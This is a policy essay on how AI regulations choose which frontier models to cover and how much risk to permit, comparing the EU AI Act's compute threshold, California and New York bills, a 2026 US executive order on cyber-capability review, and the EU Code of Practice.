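Designation by an official is the hardest trigger for developers to avoid by design, because there is no numerical threshold to stay below. An official can also designate an unusual model, such as a specialised biology system, that a general rule would miss. But developers can't predict the decision, and those with good government contacts have the best chance of influencing it.

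Two hypothetical developers show how much the choice of which models to cover matters: a small lab that distilled its model from a larger one, and a supermarket chain that trained a chatbot for its customers.

| | Large developer | Rich start-up | Small lab | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Training cost | $700 million | $280 million | $11 million | $400,000 |
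| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million | $10 million | $60 billion |
| Model is good at cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Rule: over 10^25 operations** | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Rule: over 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost** | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| **Rule: over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue** | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
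| **Rule: over $500 million in revenue** | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| **Rule: high score on a cyberattack test** | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Only the cyberattack test covers the small lab, and it is the only rule that none of the four could apply before training. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute works best as an easy first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. That seems right, provided there is another way to bring in models the filter misses.

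Outsiders should also be able to check the measurement. A New York City law on hiring software left employers to judge whether it applied to them, and very few published the audits it required. Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a warning. Outsiders can rerun a test of a model's abilities, but they need access to computing records to verify the amount of compute, and they may have no way to verify the size of a training dataset.

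### How the EU arrived at 10^25

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring but had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties on all foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. By October, negotiators for Parliament and the member states were moving towards tiers, with the heaviest duties on the most powerful models.

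In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for the models themselves. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on 10 November. About a week later the three governments circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation", in which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that harm comes from particular uses of AI, so the law should regulate uses. They also had companies to protect, including Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were trying to catch up with American rivals. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was by then an adviser to Mistral, campaigned against the rules. Supporters of the rules replied that a small company building a product on someone else's model can't repair defects in the model, so exempting the model's developer would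 leave the small company with duties it couldn't meet.

The negotiators settled late on 8 December. Developers of all general-purpose models got fairly light documentation duties, with exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. Outside estimates at the time put OpenAI's GPT-4 above that line and every European model below it. That helps explain the deal, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose the number for that reason. Parliament got binding rules for the leading models, and the three governments could tell their companies that the heavier duties would fall on American developers, at least for now.

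French President Emmanuel Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced, and his government held out until the member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024. Later that month, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in the company. Some members of Parliament felt misled, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American companies.

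Europe's advantage from the threshold didn't last. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from a dozen developers. But the EU AI Act provides ways to correct a poorly set threshold. The Commission can change it without a new law. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below it, based on criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the size of the training dataset, test results and the model's reach. Reach is presumed to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models below the threshold that may need to be designated.

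In practice, the 10^25 threshold mostly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the argument. The developer must show that a model above the threshold is harmless enough to exempt. If the model is below it, the Commission must show that the model is important enough to include, using information that it may have to get from the developer.

### California and New York settle on the same test

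In the United States, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, would have covered models that exceeded that figure and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

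A year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which uses 10^26 again. Any company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" with a few basic duties. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with the full set of duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators added the revenue test in amendments shortly before the final vote.

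The law kept the measure that Newsom had criticised in his veto and added a test of company size, which the experts he had commissioned had advised against. The most likely explanation is that the duties had become much lighter. Senate Bill 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, so a badly placed threshold does less damage than it would have under the vetoed bill. The revenue test also removed the most sympathetic opponents, since start-ups could no longer complain about the cost of writing a full safety framework. But the test exempts the rich start-up in the table above from that duty, even though its model is as good at cyberattacks as the large developer's.

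New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for their largest models. It also covered models distilled from those for more than $5 million, which would have partly addressed the distillation problem. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

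Developers had lobbied for a single standard instead of fifty, and matching definitions save them legal work. Matching definitions also let legislators copy a threshold without asking whether it is a good one. De Mooy notes that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft federal bill of 2026, also uses 10^26. The Biden administration chose that figure in 2023, and it may stay in use through several generations of models. California at least requires its technology department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, though only legislators can make them.

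### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses measured ability and official designation to determine which models are covered. It applies to only one kind of ability and contains no figure for compute or revenue.

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult White House officials, NIST and others. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and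 researchers "as appropriate".

The other was a voluntary framework, which the agencies were to design with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure security. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property while it has the model.

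The section ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing new models. This limits officials' powers under the section but not under other laws, such as the export controls the government used that same summer to suspend Anthropic's models.

The order also directs agencies to improve the security of government networks and sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order creates no right to sue the government over how officials carry it out, so a developer can't use it to challenge a designation in court.

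Because the trigger is restricted to cyber ability, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, whatever its size. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Developers declining to take part is probably the most serious of these gaps, because the NSA can't easily assess a model that nobody has submitted.

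### From 90 days to 30

An early, unsigned draft of the administration's order would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials were reacting largely to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

By May the draft was voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before their public release. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* reported that some of the companies wanted 14 days, while a group of Republican politicians wanted to require government approval for potentially dangerous systems. Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it hours beforehand.

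Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story, cites a Politico report that David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, phoned him that morning. Sacks warned that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and the night before he had worried that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk denied this, saying he spoke to Trump only after Trump had decided not to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) presents the story of the three calls as settled fact, which the evidence doesn't justify. The evidence for Sacks's influence is stronger. A source told Axios that Sacks and a White House economic official had secured the shorter window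 and the wording against licensing, and Sacks publicly praised the result.

The developers were not united. Tech Times, citing Semafor, reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the original plan for working with the government. An oversight body that treats "industry" as a single party can overlook supporters within it.

If the parties' positions were 90 days and 14, the final 30 is almost four-fifths of the way to the companies' position. But the draft counted back from public release, while the signed order counts back from release to trusted partners. If partners had a model three weeks before the public did, the government could have it for up to 51 days before public release. Several news reports mistakenly described the 30 days as running up to public release. The government therefore gave up less time than the headlines suggested, although the order does not require developers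 to give partners early access.

Sacks called the shorter window "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. In the same post, quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, he wrote that those involved had agreed the order would cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not incremental new versions. This limit matters more than the length of the window, because the order refers to a threshold, which a model can cross gradually or all at once, whereas Sacks described a jump from one model to the next. If a step-change meant a gain of 20 points on some test, a developer could release four new versions, each 10 points better than the last, and gain 40 points without a review. Officials could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one they reviewed,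 but people outside the government and the companies it has briefed don't know whether they do.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished on time. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to a group that reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the officials also told the companies the framework would not be published.

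The public knows about its scope only from leaks. It applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, according to an Axios report cited in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Politico's sources said it covers only American developers' top products and exempts cheaper ones.

If the leaks are accurate, the framework exempts open models, for which a review before release would be most useful. A developer can withdraw or restrict a closed model after a problem appears, but nobody can recall an open one once people have downloaded it. The likely reason for the exemption is competition with China, whose leading developers release open models. The American government can't make DeepSeek submit a model for review, and it may not want to slow down the American companies that compete with it. But developers inside the framework have to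 wait up to 30 days while rivals outside it don't, so they have an obvious interest in a single process that covers everyone. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made the related complaint that a voluntary scheme for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework, as *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not answer. It was apparently still secret in early December, when the administration was busy with the White House Accord. *White House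 Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the accord as a move away from government review and towards self-policing.

### Should the threshold be secret?

Part of the case for secrecy is strong, because published tests would help developers train to the answers and might reveal which software the NSA knows how to attack. A Semafor columnist adds that the framework's real use is to warn the government early about new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep secret anyway. He also suspects there is little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

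The risk of gaming is a weaker reason to hide the threshold itself. A developer that wants to avoid review can decline to take part, so it doesn't need to keep its model just below the threshold. Officials have also briefed the companies with the most skill and motive to game the threshold, though perhaps not on its exact level. Secrecy also gives careless developers an excuse, because they can truthfully say they didn't know their model might qualify.

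Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Officials generally left them and open-source companies out of the briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company can't sensibly agree to terms it hasn't seen, and Semafor reported that some might stay out for that reason. This gives incumbents an advantage, though perhaps by accident. A large developer can plan its launch around the review and tell customers that the government has examined its model, while a smaller competitor may not know whether to ask for a review.

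Publishing the threshold would also let outsiders check that the government treats companies alike. Without a public threshold, it is very hard to tell whether a designation is fair or vindictive. Senator Mark Warner, who welcomed the NSA's role, said he would watch for attempts to use the tests to pressure companies politically. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had a similar concern about how trusted partners are chosen. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organisations had early access by August under unpublished criteria.

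De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and classifying only the tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length or chip performance at which a product needed a licence, but kept its assessment methods secret. She wants officials to state which kinds of cyber ability trigger a review, what evidence they require and how the NSA director decides, so that a developer could predict before training ends whether its model would be covered.

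The precedent fits only partly, because cyber ability has no unit like the length of an encryption key, which an engineer can read off a specification. People can easily disagree about what a phrase like "automated cyberattacks" covers. De Mooy proposes adding a public screen, based on compute or ability, so that developers know when to expect a review. If the screen were set at 10^26 operations, for example, any developer with a model above that figure would know to contact the NSA, and the classified tests would determine whether the model is covered. This combination keeps the sensitive material secret and gives every company the same notice. It would still miss the small lab's distilled model unless officials could also call in models below the screen, as the European Commission can.

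A published threshold wouldn't show whether the NSA had applied it correctly. The agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends adding independent assessors between these two steps. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. They could catch technical errors without making the tests public. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better placed to resist pressure from developers than from the government.

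## Agreeing how much risk is permitted

Even when everyone agrees that a model is covered, someone still has to decide how much risk to permit. Few negotiators want to put that level in writing, because any level above zero means accepting that people might die, and zero would rule out almost every capable model. Most texts on AI therefore describe the permitted risk in words instead of giving a number.

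### Ways to state the level

The most exact option is to set a maximum probability for harm of a given severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples from older industries. American aviation limits the probability of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

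Parties that agree on a number must also agree on the unit it applies to. If they applied aviation's figure to each query, the developer of a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day could cause a catastrophe every day without exceeding the limit. If they applied it to each year that a model is in use, the limit would be a thousand times stricter than the level the nuclear regulator calls broadly acceptable.

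Someone also has to estimate the probability. Even with no accidents, it would take about 30,000 model-years of use to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in 10,000 per model-year. Any estimate made sooner has to rely on expert judgement about attackers and safeguards, and the developer employs many of the experts. The developer may gain more from a favourable estimate than from a higher risk limit.

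Negotiators can also adopt a risk limit from another industry, but they have to decide which industry AI resembles. One reason to set a stricter limit than aviation's is that people who catch an engineered disease, unlike air passengers, did not choose the risk. Another is that one outbreak could kill far more people than any plane crash. A developer would rather compare its model to a search engine or a chemistry textbook, neither of which needs a license. Some developers make no comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% both for justifying departures from other industries' norms and for asking the public or regulators what risk they would accept.

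A marginal-risk test permits a model that adds little to the risk that already exists. European transport regulators use a similar rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The argument for the test is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the result depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

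If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can grow without any single model failing the test. For example, if each new model adds a permitted 10% to the risk posed by the last one, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. Two developers can also justify their releases by pointing to each other's. A fixed baseline, like OpenAI's 2021 one, prevents this. Developers that release second gain most from a moving baseline, because the first developer has already raised it.

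A cost-benefit test permits a release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Suppose a model would bring the public $20 billion of benefits a year but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The test would permit any annual probability of disaster below 2%, which is 200 times the one in 10,000 at which the nuclear regulator draws its line. If the developer counted only its own stake, say $5 billion of profit against the loss of a company worth $100 billion, it could accept 5%. (All these figures are hypothetical.)

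Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, because it doesn't work well for harms that nobody can price. They note that Meta nevertheless assesses benefits alongside risks, and that Anthropic weighs the two when it defines its deployment standards. Whoever argues for the benefits has an advantage, because sales and time saved are much easier to document than a rare catastrophe.

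The remaining option is a qualitative standard such as "unreasonable risk", which has some meaning in American law. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and the possible loss is $10 billion. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the filter cuts the annual probability of that loss by half a percentage point or by a tenth of a point. Under the first estimate, the filter saves an average of $50 million a year and leaving it out is unreasonable, but under the second it saves only $10 million and the developer can leave it out.

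This vagueness helps the developer before release, when it applies the standard to itself, but may hurt it badly after a disaster, when a jury applies the standard with hindsight. It also puts a careful company at a disadvantage if a careless competitor interprets the phrase more loosely. Legislators benefit most reliably, because they can support safety without naming an acceptable number of deaths.

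### Who wrote the EU's code

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no permitted level of risk. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, explains how signatories should choose one.

Independent chairs and vice-chairs chosen by the AI Office wrote the chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the process, in which hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part. A first consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs also held separate workshops for model providers and met representatives of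 member states and the European Parliament.

The main complaint about the process concerned those workshops. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that the workshops gave the companies privileged access. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they had little opportunity to speak. The AI Act itself gives providers and other participants different roles. It allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

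The chairs say they were independent, had no financial interests in the matter and tried to make the process as open as possible. When the final text appeared, they added that it had involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, without listing them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces this statement alongside the code.

Both accounts can be true. Hundreds of written submissions show that many people could comment, but not whose comments influenced the text. The chairs also had a good reason to talk to the companies, because the code is voluntary and would have achieved little if nobody had signed it. Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, used this point to press for a weaker text, warning that if the code went beyond the Act, signatories would be at a disadvantage to companies that stayed out. In the bargaining model, the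 companies' outside option was to comply with the Act in their own way, and Meta took it. An oversight body that needs separate meetings with companies could at least publish what the companies asked for and which requests it accepted.

Companies and civil society also disagreed about the draft itself. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called parts of it overly complex and inflexible, and argued that they would use up limited risk management resources with no clear benefit. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* welcomed the measure on risk acceptance criteria because it would make release decisions more transparent, but criticised the weaker transparency requirements overall.

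*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the civil liberties group CDT, objected that the draft had moved privacy to a list of optional risks and left out environmental harm. The final text partly addresses this by requiring developers to consider risks to fundamental rights, with discrimination, privacy and the environment among the examples. But such a risk needs a permitted level only if the developer decides it is systemic. Four risks always count as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

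### What changed between March and July 2025

The chairs cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to 10, partly by merging them. Some of the changes permitted more risk and others permitted less.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Developers separate acceptable tiers from unacceptable ones | Developers define measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached |
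| Acceptance criteria | "Pre-defined" criteria, used to "inform" the decision to proceed | Criteria justified in the safety framework; the developer proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Safety margin | Allows for uncertainty in measurement | Also allows for later improvement and for safeguards that fail |
| Similar models | "Safely derived" from a "safe originator model" | "Similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" |

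METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework*, which draws mainly on the third draft, shows what the earlier tiers might have looked like. Its unacceptable tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models whose expert-level guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. These models are unacceptable only without adequate safeguards, so a developer could still release one after adding them.

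The final code requires developers to define tiers by what the model can do, describe the safeguards each tier would need and keep at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a developer has two tiers and its new model reaches both, the developer must add a third. The code does not require developers to label any tier unacceptable. This matches how they already operate, since safeguards can make a dangerous ability less risky, but it means that a company never has to name the point at which it would stop.

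The condition for release became stricter. Under the draft, signatories would compare the results of the risk analysis with the criteria and use the comparison "to inform" the decision. Under the final text, they will "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

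They must also judge the overall risk, because small risks add up. If each of the four listed risks had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about one in 2,500. A developer that checked each risk separately against a limit of one in 5,000 would approve the model, even though the total risk was twice that limit.

The final code is more specific about the safety margin than METR's example, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. Developers have to allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that attackers get around. They must describe the margin to the AI Office in a report on each model. A developer in a hurry will probably choose a small margin, and the Office will have to explain why it is too small without a standard figure for comparison.

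The allowance for similar models adds a marginal-risk test to the code. A model qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The developer then doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to the model for studies after release. The names in the third draft implied that the new model had to descend from the safe one, but the final version doesn't require this. A developer can therefore compare two separately trained models if it knows enough about both.

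This saves testers from repeating work on a model that is no more dangerous than the last, but the starting point is lenient. Any model already on the market when the code appeared can serve as a reference, even if it was never assessed under the code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Developers may also disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and a newer model can become a reference once it has been through the full process, so the baseline could drift upwards over several generations.

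The code's security rules contain another moving baseline. The code does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if anybody can download a more capable one. This is logical because a thief would gain little, but it also means that a company that publishes a powerful open model, even one that hasn't signed the code, reduces the security duties of the signatories.

### The developer chooses, but in advance

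Under the code, a developer chooses its own permitted risk level but must write it down in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regards this timing as critical because companies then can't adjust their tolerance while deciding whether to release a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same point and contrasts setting the level in advance with using discretion around the time of release.

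A written risk level helps when, for example, a developer has spent a year and $500 million on a model and gets a worrying test result a month before launch. Its managers could otherwise persuade themselves that the result is tolerable. With a written level, they have to add safeguards, delay the launch or change the level, and the AI Office can see any change.

However, "in advance" can mean shortly before release. A developer must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, when it probably already knows most of its test results. A second deadline, four weeks after the developer notifies the Commission that the model is covered, may come earlier. The final commitment also omits the word "pre-defined", which was in the draft. CSET and AI Frontiers are right about the code's purpose, but its deadlines guarantee less than the two sources suggest,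 at least for a company's first framework. For later models, the strength of the commitment depends on how easily the company can amend the framework.

A developer can also choose an extremely lenient level at the start. To limit this, the code requires the developer to justify to the AI Office how its criteria keep the risks acceptable, and to estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. If a company expects to stay below its next tier for ten years, that tier is probably too high to be useful. But the code doesn't define "acceptable", so the Office would have no definition against which to judge the justification. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission can still reject a weak justification and ultimately impose a fine.

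An oversight body needs staff who can argue with a developer's experts if it is to reject the level of risk the developer proposes. In July 2025 the chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow cutting-edge developments. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, so a unit of 100 could assign several specialists to each.

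The public may never learn what level of risk a company has accepted on its behalf. Companies publish only summaries, only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. This is CSET's reading, which is more accurate than AI Frontiers' description of publication as a firm duty.

### Harm and release in three American bills

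California and New York legislators defined the harm much more precisely than the EU's drafters did, but they were less successful in barring releases that might cause it.

| | California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
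| Financial damage | $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes by the model | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Bar on release | Yes, if the risk is "unreasonable" | None | Yes, if the risk is "unreasonable" | None |

The figures determine which disasters count. Only SB 1047 would have covered an attack by a model on a power grid that caused $700 million of damage but no injuries. If a terrorist with expert-level help from a model killed 60 people with a chemical weapon, the incident would meet SB 53's definition but not the original RAISE Act's. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether 60 deaths are "mass casualties". SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a hundred separate attacks causing $20 million of damage each would not count.

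The two Californian bills also set different baselines for marginal risk. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model, which included anything that a smaller AI model might provide. SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. SB 53's baseline is better because a developer can't excuse its own model by pointing out that another developer's chatbot provides the same information.

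SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Amendments in August 2024 softened a related duty by replacing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care". SB 53, which followed the veto of SB 1047, does not include the prohibition. It requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, but sets no level of risk at which the developer must withhold a model.

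The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed revived the bar in almost the same words, prohibiting large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul's amendments removed the bar and replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk". But the amendments didn't pass until early 2026, so the bill she signed in December 2025 still contained the bar, and anyone who reads only that bill could mistakenly think New York has one.

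Opponents of such bars fairly argued that a developer can't know before release how a court will interpret "unreasonable", and can't recall an open model if it guesses wrong. Removing the bar also changed less than it seems to, since victims can still sue for negligence after a disaster. But a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic, and a bar would have given the state a reason to act before anyone was hurt. California and New York now rely, like the EU, on levels that developers choose, though the EU at least requires its signatories to justify the level and to stop if they exceed it.

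### Who should decide

Developers argue that they should set the level because they have the expertise, and that estimates of risk are too immature for a government to write into law. A number fixed today might prohibit a harmless model or permit a dangerous one, and officials would be slow to correct it. Some research supports this argument. Ziosi and colleagues describe tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an open problem, and the methods that work for reactors and aircraft remain largely untested on AI models.

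The opposing argument is that the public's acceptable level of risk is a political choice. A developer's engineers may know better than anyone whether a model could help a terrorist, but that doesn't qualify them to weigh deaths against the benefits of a better coding assistant. The developer also keeps most of the profit, while strangers bear most of the harm. CSET found that almost no companies had defined their acceptable level of risk, and observed that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution.

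The political argument is stronger on the question of who should set the level. Immature estimates are a reason for wide margins and frequent revision whether a company or a government sets it. The practical objection to governments is more serious. They have mostly avoided the task, and the shared thresholds they promised in Seoul never replaced the companies' own. A government that fears losing a technological race may also choose a more lenient level than a cautious company would, and it may care little about victims abroad.

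Splitting the decision would answer part of each objection. A public authority could set the severity of harm and two probabilities, as the UK's nuclear regulator does, and developers could estimate where their models fall. Suppose a developer estimates the risk at one in 100,000 but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true figure would lie between one in a million and one in 10,000, the range in which a nuclear operator has to keep reducing the risk. Even an estimate this rough would show what the developer had to do.

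Experts broadly favour sharing the decision. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a project of the OECD and researchers at Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected views in September and October 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part (44%) rated their agreement with up to 98 statements on a five-point scale. Members of the public could comment in a separate consultation.

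Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, which outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They saw conflicts of interest as an important problem, including the danger that companies would understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most thought that a company should disclose publicly when a model exceeds a threshold.

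The survey's chart appears to list the statements from least to most popular. If so, panels of stakeholders were the most popular choice for setting thresholds, followed by governments and companies together. Companies alone were the least popular choice, and letting companies decide now and governments later was only slightly more popular. Among possible advisers, academics ranked first and the general public last.

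The experts agreed much less on how to justify a particular threshold. Judging by the order of the chart, cost-benefit analysis was the most popular basis for a risk threshold, ahead of expert opinion and limits from other industries, with people's preferences last. This ranking fits poorly with the view that acceptable risk is a political choice. The experts seem to want many groups involved, but to give technical analysis more weight than the public's tolerance for risk.

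The survey is useful evidence of what policy specialists think, but it has weaknesses. Only about 127 people answered the question about who should decide. Many participants came from a network that exists to bring governments, companies and civil society together, so their support for panels isn't surprising. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made thresholds seem desirable. The survey also doesn't show that a panel would choose better limits than a regulator or a company. A panel would still need someone to appoint its members and a rule for handling disagreements, and developers would have strong reasons to bargain over both.

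## Turning permitted risk into capability thresholds

Once the parties agree on a permitted level of risk, they have to decide which capability would push the risk above that level. A party that lost the argument about risk can reopen it at this stage.

### From a risk level to an ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to derive capability thresholds from a permitted level of risk. A company or regulator first states the permitted level, then builds a risk model that maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm. Finally, the company or regulator looks for the ability at which the risk would exceed the permitted level without further safeguards. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers only have to check whether a model has it.

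Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack with a biological weapon, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. (All these numbers are invented.) If the permitted risk is 0.02 extra successful attacks a year, the total may rise to 0.03 and each group's chance of success to 0.3%. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to triple an attacker's chance of success.

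If an intelligence agency instead estimates 30 attempts a year, the starting risk is 0.03 attacks, the permitted total is 0.05, and each group's chance of success may rise only to about 0.17%, or 1.67 times the baseline. A model that doubles an attacker's chance would then exceed the threshold, although it would be below the threshold with ten attempts. In general, with N attempts, a baseline chance p and R permitted extra attacks, the model may multiply the chance of success by up to 1 + R/(Np).

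| Assumption | Attempts a year | Baseline chance | Permitted extra attacks | Highest permitted chance | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.3% | 3 |
| More groups are trying | 30 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.17% | 1.67 |
| Attackers are less competent | 10 | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.25% | 5 |
| The permitted level is halved | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.2% | 2 |
| The model attracts ten more groups | 10, then 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.15% | 1.5 |

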